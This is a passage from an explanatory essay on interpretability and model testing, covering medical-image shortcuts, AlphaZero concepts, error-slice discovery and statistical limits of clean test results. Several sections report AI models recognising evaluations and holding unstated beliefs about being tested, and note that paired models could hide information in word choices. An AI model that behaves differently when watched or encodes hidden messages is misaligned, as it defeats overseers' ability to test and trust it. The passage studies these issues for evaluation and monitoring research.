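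To test whether splitting is useful, they measured how many labels the network has to list to be reasonably sure of including the right one. To include the right label 88 per cent of the time on ImageNet, the version with split features needed lists 66 per cent as long as the original's. This improvement is objective, and a feature doesn't need a name to pass the test.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

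Ilyas and colleagues think that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people while a network relies on non-robust features. In the example with three features, cloudiness, the lit screen and the red value of the pixel each indicate the right class 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A network that combines them optimally adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to its score for each feature that points to class A and subtracts 2.2 for each that points to B. If a photograph has a cloudy sky, a screen that is off and a high red value, the sky and the screen cancel out. The total is then 2.2, and the network gives class A a probability of 90 per cent because of the pixel.

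Someone who knew only about the sky and the screen could still give an explanation that predicts most of the network's answers. They would be right on the 82 per cent of photographs where the two agree, because the pixel alone can't outweigh both, and guessing on the rest would bring them to 91 per cent overall. But their explanation would be useless for the remaining 18 per cent, where the pixel always decides. An explanation of this photograph that mentioned only the cloudy sky would sound convincing but be wrong about why the network chose A.

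The conflict between faithful and meaningful explanations comes from unintelligible features, not from non-robust features as such. An explanation that mentions a fragile detail, such as a cat's whiskers, can be both faithful and meaningful.

The conflict also depends on what people want from an explanation. "The red value of the ninth pixel in the seventeenth row was high" is short and exact, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't explain why that pixel should indicate class A, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether the pixel will still do so next year. An exact statement of the faint pattern would not even be short, because it would have to list 3,072 pluses and minuses.

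An incomplete explanation can also be faithful if it includes a measure of how much it leaves out. In the example, a researcher could report that the sky and the screen cancelled out and that something unidentified contributed 2.2. This would be true, and readers would know not to treat the clouds as a reason to trust the answer. Sparse autoencoders make a rough version of this possible, since researchers can measure the difference between the network's values and the autoencoder's approximation of them. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues therefore applies to explanations that are supposed to be complete. It is a good reason to distrust an explanation made only of familiar concepts when nobody has measured the remainder.

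Ilyas and colleagues recommend building human preferences into training. Colin and colleagues' results suggest one way to do this, by rewarding features that respond to a limited part of the picture. DINOv3's training encourages such features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's, although it is also one of the most capable of the six networks. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that this part of the training explains the better result.

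### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words to human vocabulary for the concepts networks learn, because they think familiar names encourage researchers to see networks as more humanlike than they are. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet investigated.

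They also tested whether a language model could learn new words. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, so they added words and trained only the numbers for those words, using examples of preferred responses. A user could then put a new word in an ordinary request. One word controlled the length of responses, and another made them more varied. A third stood for a response the model would rate as good, so researchers could use it in a request and study what the model produced.

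The words for length and variety convey human concepts to the model, which helps people control it but doesn't help them understand anything new. The word for a good response names a concept of the model's, so people can refer to it before they understand it, much as doctors can name a disease before they know its cause. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They think a new word will succeed only if the concept is just beyond what people already know, so that they can learn it with help. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts from a machine in this way.

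This condition excludes many of the features that cause the most trouble. A researcher could name the faint pattern and write a program to detect it. Engineers could then discuss the pattern, test for it and remove it from their photographs. This would be valuable, but the pattern would remain unintelligible, like "JPEG quality", because people would need the program to know when it was there.

Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the difference between human and machine concepts, since such systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do. They reject the view that the difference will disappear as networks improve. Colin and colleagues found the foundation models harder to understand than older networks, which fits the expectation of a widening difference better than the view that it will disappear. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that a complete map of a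 network's parts would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand the system in any meaningful sense.

### Translating internal values into ordinary language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that relies entirely on existing words. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One turns the original model's internal values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the values the description must contain.

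The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic's researchers examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, so this may be weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that people need new words to understand AI. The training explicitly rewards only reconstruction, not descriptions that are understandable or faithful. The two copies could in principle come to use some words as a private code, so that a choice between "large" and "big" carried information no reader would notice. The experiments in which sequences of numbers passed on a preference for owls show that language models can pick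 up signals of this sort. The description also omits whatever the second copy fails to reconstruct.

Anthropic nevertheless now puts more effort into tools with immediate uses than into complete explanations. For years, its interpretability team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Another is that the team needs to investigate why models have misbehaved. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

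These decisions show that two of the leading teams no longer want safety work to wait for a complete explanation. They don't rule out complete explanations, and Cammarata's essay argues that the prospects are better than most researchers had thought. But a monitor can be useful without one if it reliably detects a few things that people can already name, such as a model's belief that it is being tested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried something similar with single neurons, selected partly by their descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had the advantage of those examples and could also use any predictive information in the model, including information that no description mentioned.

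## Medical images and chess: signals the experts did not know

People can tell cats from dogs, so researchers working with photographs of them only had to find out how a network does it. With some medical images, experts did not know that the classes could be told apart.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels of the retina, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (which provides the sharpest vision and has the fovea at its centre). Poplin and colleagues, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks' estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years for age and 11.23 mmHg for systolic blood pressure.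 They also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two classes. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, the AUC for predicting whether a patient smoked was 0.71.

Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from retinal photographs better than chance, according to research cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) points out that nobody trains them to do it. They also have little reason to learn, because they normally know the patient's sex already. The difference is therefore not obvious, but people might still be able to learn to see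 it.

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then reported a similar result, obtained with software that requires no programming. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, gives the network's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5 per cent. Accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from a different source. Most of the signal therefore carries over to new patients and cameras, but the network had probably also learned something specific to the original collection.

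Researchers first looked for an explanation with heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. The maps highlighted different areas. Korot and colleagues' network relied on the area around the fovea, and others on the optic disc or the blood vessels. In one network, the optic disc counted mostly as evidence for a man and the macula mostly as evidence for a woman. Even a consistent map would not have shown what differs between men and women in the area it marked.

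Other researchers measured properties that already had names. *Futuristic Variations and Analysis in Fundus Images Corresponding to Biological Traits* (2023) lists three that earlier work had linked to sex: the angle between the optic disc and the macula, the angles of the blood vessels, and the path of the arteries. Research on the Japanese island of Kumejima has combined measurements of this kind into a "fundus sex index". *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examines whether the index is related to height or eye length, either of which would be an ordinary explanation for its link to sex.

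Small differences in many measurements might be enough, as they were with the 1,000 pixel channels. A normally distributed measurement whose average differs between men and women by 0.3 standard deviations has an AUC of only about 0.58, but 79 independent measurements of this kind would together reach 0.97. The network's answer would then be hard to explain even if an ophthalmologist could understand every measurement behind it.

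More recent work has not settled the question. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, also from Kumejima, calls the features responsible for the prediction elusive, despite heat maps and measurements. The study of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, found that networks could predict sex from photographs of damaged eyes too, at least as well as earlier networks trained on somewhat larger collections. The paper suggests that the disease may affect men's and women's eyes differently and so give a network extra clues. That gives researchers a place to look for new differences but does not yet describe them.

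### Recorded race in X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found a similar signal, for patients' self-reported race, in X-rays and other scans. Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in medical images, and the researchers regard it as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya first, so the work is usually cited under that name.)

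The main tests used more than 800,000 chest X-rays from three collections. Banerjee and colleagues also tested other parts of the body, and they tried to predict race from possible explanations alone, such as body mass index (weight relative to height). The AUCs below are for identifying Black patients:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same source as in training | 0.95–0.99 |
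| Chest X-rays, different source | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, same source | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans, different source | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-rays of the neck | 0.92 |
| Mammograms | 0.84 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Chest X-rays without bone-density features | 0.94–0.96 |

None of the explanations comes close to accounting for the result. Combining them could help, but probably not enough. In the CheXpert dataset, body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and diagnosed diseases alone gave 0.57. If the two were independent and roughly normally distributed, they would together reach about 0.59. A network that saw the X-rays reached 0.98.

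The signal was also hard to locate. Banerjee and colleagues filtered out fine detail in some tests and broad shading in others, and covered or cropped parts of the images. Networks could still predict race, so the information must be spread across the image.

A network may pick up this information without any training on race. Banerjee and colleagues trained one to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from them. That layer reached an AUC of 0.86. Like any concept probe, this test does not show that the network used the information to detect disease, but the researchers worried that it might. If relying on race led a network to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would not notice the cause of the error.

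Part of the signal may come from how hospitals produce the X-rays. In 2024 William Lotter reported that technical settings for taking and processing chest X-rays influence networks' predictions of race. To that extent the feature is an artefact in Buckner's sense and can be described in ordinary terms. It is unclear how much of the AUC of 0.98 these settings explain. Because the networks also did well on X-rays from other hospitals, the signal can't be peculiar to one hospital's equipment, though several hospitals might share the same practices.

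### The hospital in the picture

Researchers can sometimes name an unexpected cue as soon as they find it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using about 158,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health.

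A network trained on X-rays from these two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify an X-ray's source almost without error. One cue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right, because the markers differed between hospitals. Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any X-ray from the other source, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

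This was an intelligible shortcut. A radiologist would not think to use the marker to diagnose pneumonia, but anyone can see it once somebody points it out. Zech and colleagues could also check the explanation, because they knew which hospital each X-ray came from. Researchers studying retinas and race have tried plausible explanations, but so far these leave most of the networks' accuracy unexplained.

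### Clever Hans and the Actually Smart Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. A study found the horse was responding to slight cues from its questioner, so it needed a questioner who knew the answer. The pneumonia detector similarly needed X-rays from the same two sources. Researchers now call a network's reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans problem.

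The philosopher Florian Boge (2024) describes an opposite problem in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Boge imagines a network that succeeds because it tracks a real property of its subject that holds well beyond the training data, but that its makers cannot recognise. If Hans had been like this, the horse would have kept giving the right answers after the questioner left the room, and nobody would have known how.

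Boge's problem arises when a feature is hard or impossible for people to recognise, occurs throughout a large body of data, and is very useful for prediction. Scientists could then predict accurately without understanding why their predictions worked, and they would lack the concepts to build their own theory. Changing the conditions exposes a Clever Hans because its cue disappears, but an Actually Smart Hans keeps succeeding, so the change does not reveal what it is using.

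Boge doubts that networks have real concepts. He thinks they have "functional concept proxies", which can replace a concept in some tasks but fail in others where a real concept would still work. His best evidence comes from a study in which physicists trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They suspected that it relied on the particle's mass, which people calculate from the raw measurements. To test this, they weighted the simulated events so that the distribution of masses was flat and mass no longer helped to identify those collisions. In the simplest version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing.

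In another study, a network called SciNet had to compress a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and then predict its position. One number came to follow the pendulum's damping constant and another its spring constant, while the third hardly changed. Nobody had given the network these concepts, but physicists recognised them only because they already knew which quantities to compare with its numbers. Boge worries about a future network whose numbers correspond to something as strange as quantum entanglement was when physicists first thought of it.

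He believes this could easily happen soon, but in his detailed examples the networks found quantities physicists already knew. Protein folding comes closer. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who said in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions of a protein's structure but had not directly increased understanding of how the structure follows from the sequence. The retinal networks may be another case, but researchers would have to show that the unexplained part of the signal comes from the eye and not from the way clinics photograph it.

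The published cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers choose them for being surprising. A network that detects pneumonia from the same white patches as a radiologist would not be reported as one of them. A signal that no one can explain today may also be explained later. Boge himself mentions Rydberg's formula for the spacing of the lines in a spectrum, which fitted the data before anyone had the concepts to explain it. Niels Bohr later said that the formula had been a major influence on his model of the atom.

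### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn what a network has learned, because people have been recording their knowledge of the game for centuries and a program can measure how good a move is. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations. Although the network is not a discriminator, its training also rewards only good predictions.

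In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They used parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and more than a hundred concepts they programmed themselves. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to subtler ones, such as the safety of the king. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested the probes on other positions.

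Probes could predict many of the concepts well from the trained network, but much less well from the raw position or from an untrained network. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result using only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because it relates the concept of piece value to the network's output.

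A network can therefore arrive at human concepts without human examples or labels, at least in a game whose rules people and machines share. This supports the idea that some concepts are natural for many learners to find. But AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones. During training, its internal values came to resemble Stockfish's measure of threats, then moved away from it as AlphaZero grew stronger. When the researchers broke the network's internal values into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

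Copies of the same system, trained separately in the same way, also developed different preferences. In one common opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. One copy gave the first reply a probability of 92.8 per cent and the second 2.0 per cent, while another copy gave them 5.5 and 89.2 per cent.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but typically with 50 to 65 per cent accuracy by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers are increasingly alien. They may be right, but accuracy could also fall because the last layers choose a move, which may not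 require keeping every fact about the position in a form that a probe can read.

### What four grandmasters learned

McGrath and colleagues could only look for concepts they already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people did not have and then teach those concepts to people. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because such positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in its training.

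For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal values after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the values after t moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible. The result is a direction in the network's values that the good plan follows further than the bad one at every step. They treated each direction as a possible concept and collected other positions in which the same inequalities held.

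Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers trained the student on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. It improved faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

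The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and worked out the main directions in which its values varied for each set. They then rebuilt each concept's direction v from k directions of each kind and calculated

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

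They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original ones. The test shows that human games represent a concept less well than AlphaZero's games do, but it can't rule out that someone has had the idea before.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player had three or four concepts of his or her own, with four puzzles for each concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

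| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. If each concept is treated as one observation, the published counts give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

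The cause of the gain is also unclear. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because these players always search for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

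One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, attacking a knight and provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and have the better position, because the pawn move had exposed Black's king. White would otherwise have been losing. Every part of this plan is familiar to a strong player, but the combination breaks the usual rules about protecting valuable pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

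At least some of the best players in the world could grasp these unfamiliar concepts. The study does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that another program could learn from examples, and they looked only for ones that correspond to a single direction in the network's values. But the candidates they discarded were not necessarily too hard for people, since some were probably well known already and others may have applied to only one position.

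The grandmasters also began to recognise something in new positions before anyone could say clearly what it was. Schut and colleagues describe one of the concepts roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they admit that it is not obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. Doctors could try to learn in the same way, by studying retinal photographs labelled with the patient's sex. A test on new photographs would show whether they had learned to see the difference.

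## What a test can show when the deciding feature has no name

People who test a network usually vary conditions they can name, because they have to choose or take the test photographs with some condition in mind. Experiments on animals can go wrong in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. Their skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

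*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of test that go beyond the usual held-out test. A stratified test compares a network's accuracy on different groups of inputs, such as photographs of lighter and darker skin. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the answer changes as it should. A shifted test uses inputs produced differently from the training data, for instance by a new camera. Someone has to choose the groups in a stratified test and the change in a contrastive test, so either test may miss a feature nobody has thought of.

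### Four combinations of sky and screen

Suppose two cameras took the photographs of classes A and B. One has a faulty sensor that makes the red value of the ninth pixel in the seventeenth row high. This camera took 95 per cent of the A photographs and 5 per cent of the B photographs, so the red value agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. The network relies only on this value.

A tester suspects that the network relies on the sky or the screen. To find out, the tester collects 2,000 new photographs, 500 for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and screen on or off. Half of each 500 belong to class A, and the same two cameras take them in the same proportions as before. Later, the tester repeats the test with a new camera that has no fault:

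| Cameras | Clear, screen on | Clear, screen off | Cloudy, screen on | Cloudy, screen off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A new one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(In a real test, chance would move each figure by a percentage point or two.)

The test with the old cameras lets the tester rule out the sky and the screen as the basis for the network's answers. A network that relied only on the sky would call every cloudy photograph A and would be right half the time in every cell. The test does not show that the network recognises whatever makes a photograph an A.

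Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem. Each two-valued condition doubles the number of cells, so 20 conditions produce more than a million cells, and the tester is unlikely to think of including the red value of one pixel. Even sorting the photographs by that red value would not be enough, because the network is right 95 per cent of the time whether the value is high or low. The tester would have to sort by both red value and class to find that the network gets every A photograph with a low value wrong.

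### Searching the mistakes

The network gets about 100 of the 2,000 photographs wrong, and in every one of them the red value disagrees with the label. A person looking through those 100 photographs would not see what they have in common, but a program might detect it.

Researchers have written programs that search for error slices, which are groups of inputs on which a network does badly, without a list of groups to check. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that the network's average loss on the group exceed its overall average by some threshold, and that the group be as coherent as possible so that people can interpret it. The 100 photographs easily meet the loss requirement, but a search that favours interpretable groups may well miss them.

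According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods grouped failures using a network's internal values, then had a person or a captioning program describe each group. These groups were often incoherent. Some newer methods start by naming visible attributes and then look for combinations of them on which the network fails, so they search among conditions that already have names.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a description from a separate captioning program may have little to do with the network's own calculation. They avoid this by searching for failures in concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on a fixed list of concepts. Their method can show, for example, that a network fails on certain birds because it misjudges whether they have webbed feet, but it can identify what caused the misjudgement only if the cause is also on the list.

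Measuring how well any of these methods finds unknown groups is also hard. *Domino* (2022) proposes scoring a method by how often it finds failing groups that researchers have already labelled. This is a reasonable check, but a good score doesn't show that the method would find a group that nobody could have labelled.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. They ran two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network that detected objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students saw 20 photographs from each group and described where they thought the network did badly. For comparison, they also saw random collections of the network's mistakes. The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network detected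 the object at least 20 percentage points less often in them than in general.

Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51 per cent were correct. The figure was 73 per cent for Domino's groups, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot's and 35 per cent for the random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups that the programs found.

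Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out only the failures from a group of similar photographs and leave out the ones the network gets right. Three people described one group of failures as broccoli on pizza, for example, but 20 such failures don't show that the network usually misses broccoli on pizza. The study shows that people readily give a group of failures a wrong description, but we can't tell from it how often the real cause of those failures was unintelligible.

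A tester who did not need a description could train a second discriminator on the photographs and their labels to tell the first network's mistakes from its correct answers. Given enough mistakes, it could learn to link A photographs that have a low red value with wrong answers. The tester would then know which of the first network's answers to distrust, but not why.

### No failures in n trials

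Sometimes there are no mistakes to search through. Suppose the faulty camera took all the A photographs and none of the B photographs. The network would then get every photograph from these cameras right, and the tester might see no failures in 3,000 trials.

If a network fails independently with probability p on each trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 per cent. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1 per cent.

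Not seeing a side effect in a trial doesn't prove that the drug never causes it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule of three in such cases. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the exact version of the rule to a method for evaluating AI systems. With no false alarms on 20 components, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that the rule of three gives. The paper adds that this limit does not cover kinds of component absent from the test.

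The limit of 0.1 per cent from the 3,000 photographs likewise holds only for new photographs from the two old cameras. The network fails half the time with a new camera, and another 3,000 photographs from the old cameras would only have lowered the limit to 0.05 per cent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers either at some rate p or at half that rate. The probability of a clean result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate, is

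[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a p of 1 per cent, this ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by about 14. With a p of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and a clean result barely changes the odds. More prompts would help, but Kaur separately requires that the prompts represent real use, and adding unrepresentative prompts does not meet that requirement.

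A test that separates the possibilities sharply needs far fewer trials. If unsafe models fail a test 90 per cent of the time and safe ones 10 per cent, a single pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. Similarly, 20 photographs from the new camera can distinguish a network that relies on the pixel from one whose accuracy stays at 95 per cent, which thousands from the old camera could not do. The first network would get 16 or more of the 20 right only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the second would do so 99.7 per cent of the time.

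### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same accuracy on a held-out test and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 4.5 per cent.

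To see whether deep networks have the same problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. The researchers then tested them on ordinary photographs, on heavily altered ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
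|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies differed from each other more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to how well it handled altered ones. The copies therefore relied on somewhat different features, and a tester could not have used the held-out test to decide which copy to choose.

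D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with networks that detect diabetic retinopathy. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. The networks' results were similar on photographs from the four types of camera used in training and varied more on a fifth type. Two of the networks were examined more closely. Their probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well for each familiar type of camera, but one network's matched better than the other's for the new type.

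These results show that a held-out score doesn't determine which features a network uses, even in ordinary training where no one has planted a pixel. The features involved may still have been intelligible, since one copy could do better than another on pixelated photographs by relying more on coarse shapes than on fine edges.

### How far apart two sources are

In the example with four cells, the tester made classes A and B identical in sky and screen, but the classes still differed in the red value. Statisticians can measure such a difference exactly. Let P(x) be the probability that one source produces the input x, and Q(x) the probability that another source does. The total variation distance between them is

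TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible input. The distance is 0 if both sources produce every input equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same input.

Suppose that an input is equally likely to come from either source. The best discriminator picks the source that produces that input more often, so it is right with probability ½ · Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, and the probabilities for each source add up to 1. The result is

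best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV(P, Q).

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula in terms of errors, and *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls it folklore. In the example, the red value is high in 95 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B. The total variation distance between A and B for the red value is ½ · (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the best accuracy from that value alone is 95 per cent.

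A person who notes only the sky and the screen replaces the photograph x with a summary s(x). The two classes can't be further apart in their summaries than in their photographs, because a discriminator that has the photograph can compute the summary and use that alone. They can be much closer, though. In the tester's photographs, each combination of sky and screen makes up a quarter of each class, so the distance between the summaries is 0 and nobody could use them to tell the classes apart better than by guessing.

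This holds for any summary, even a list of everything a person could see in the photograph. A network may therefore easily separate two sources that look exactly alike to people. But the sources may really be identical. Even if they differ, a network may fail to learn the difference, as happened with the longer parity tasks.

Testers can apply the formula by training a discriminator to separate test inputs from real ones. As Tao and colleagues point out, the distance is at least 1 minus twice the error rate of any discriminator. If a discriminator is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the distance is at least 0.6. If it does no better than chance, the inputs may still differ, because another discriminator might separate them. This method can therefore show that test inputs differ from real ones, but it can't prove that they match.

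### When a model can recognise a test

A test can mislead a tester even if every feature predicts the label equally well in test inputs and real ones, because the network may behave differently when an input looks like a test. This matters in practice for language models, because developers use safety tests to help decide whether to release them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to say which of 746 recorded interactions came from evaluations (413) and which from ordinary use (333). The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. With an AUC of 0.89, some cut-off on the model's scores must sort at least 76 per cent of an even mixture correctly, which suggests a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two kinds of record.

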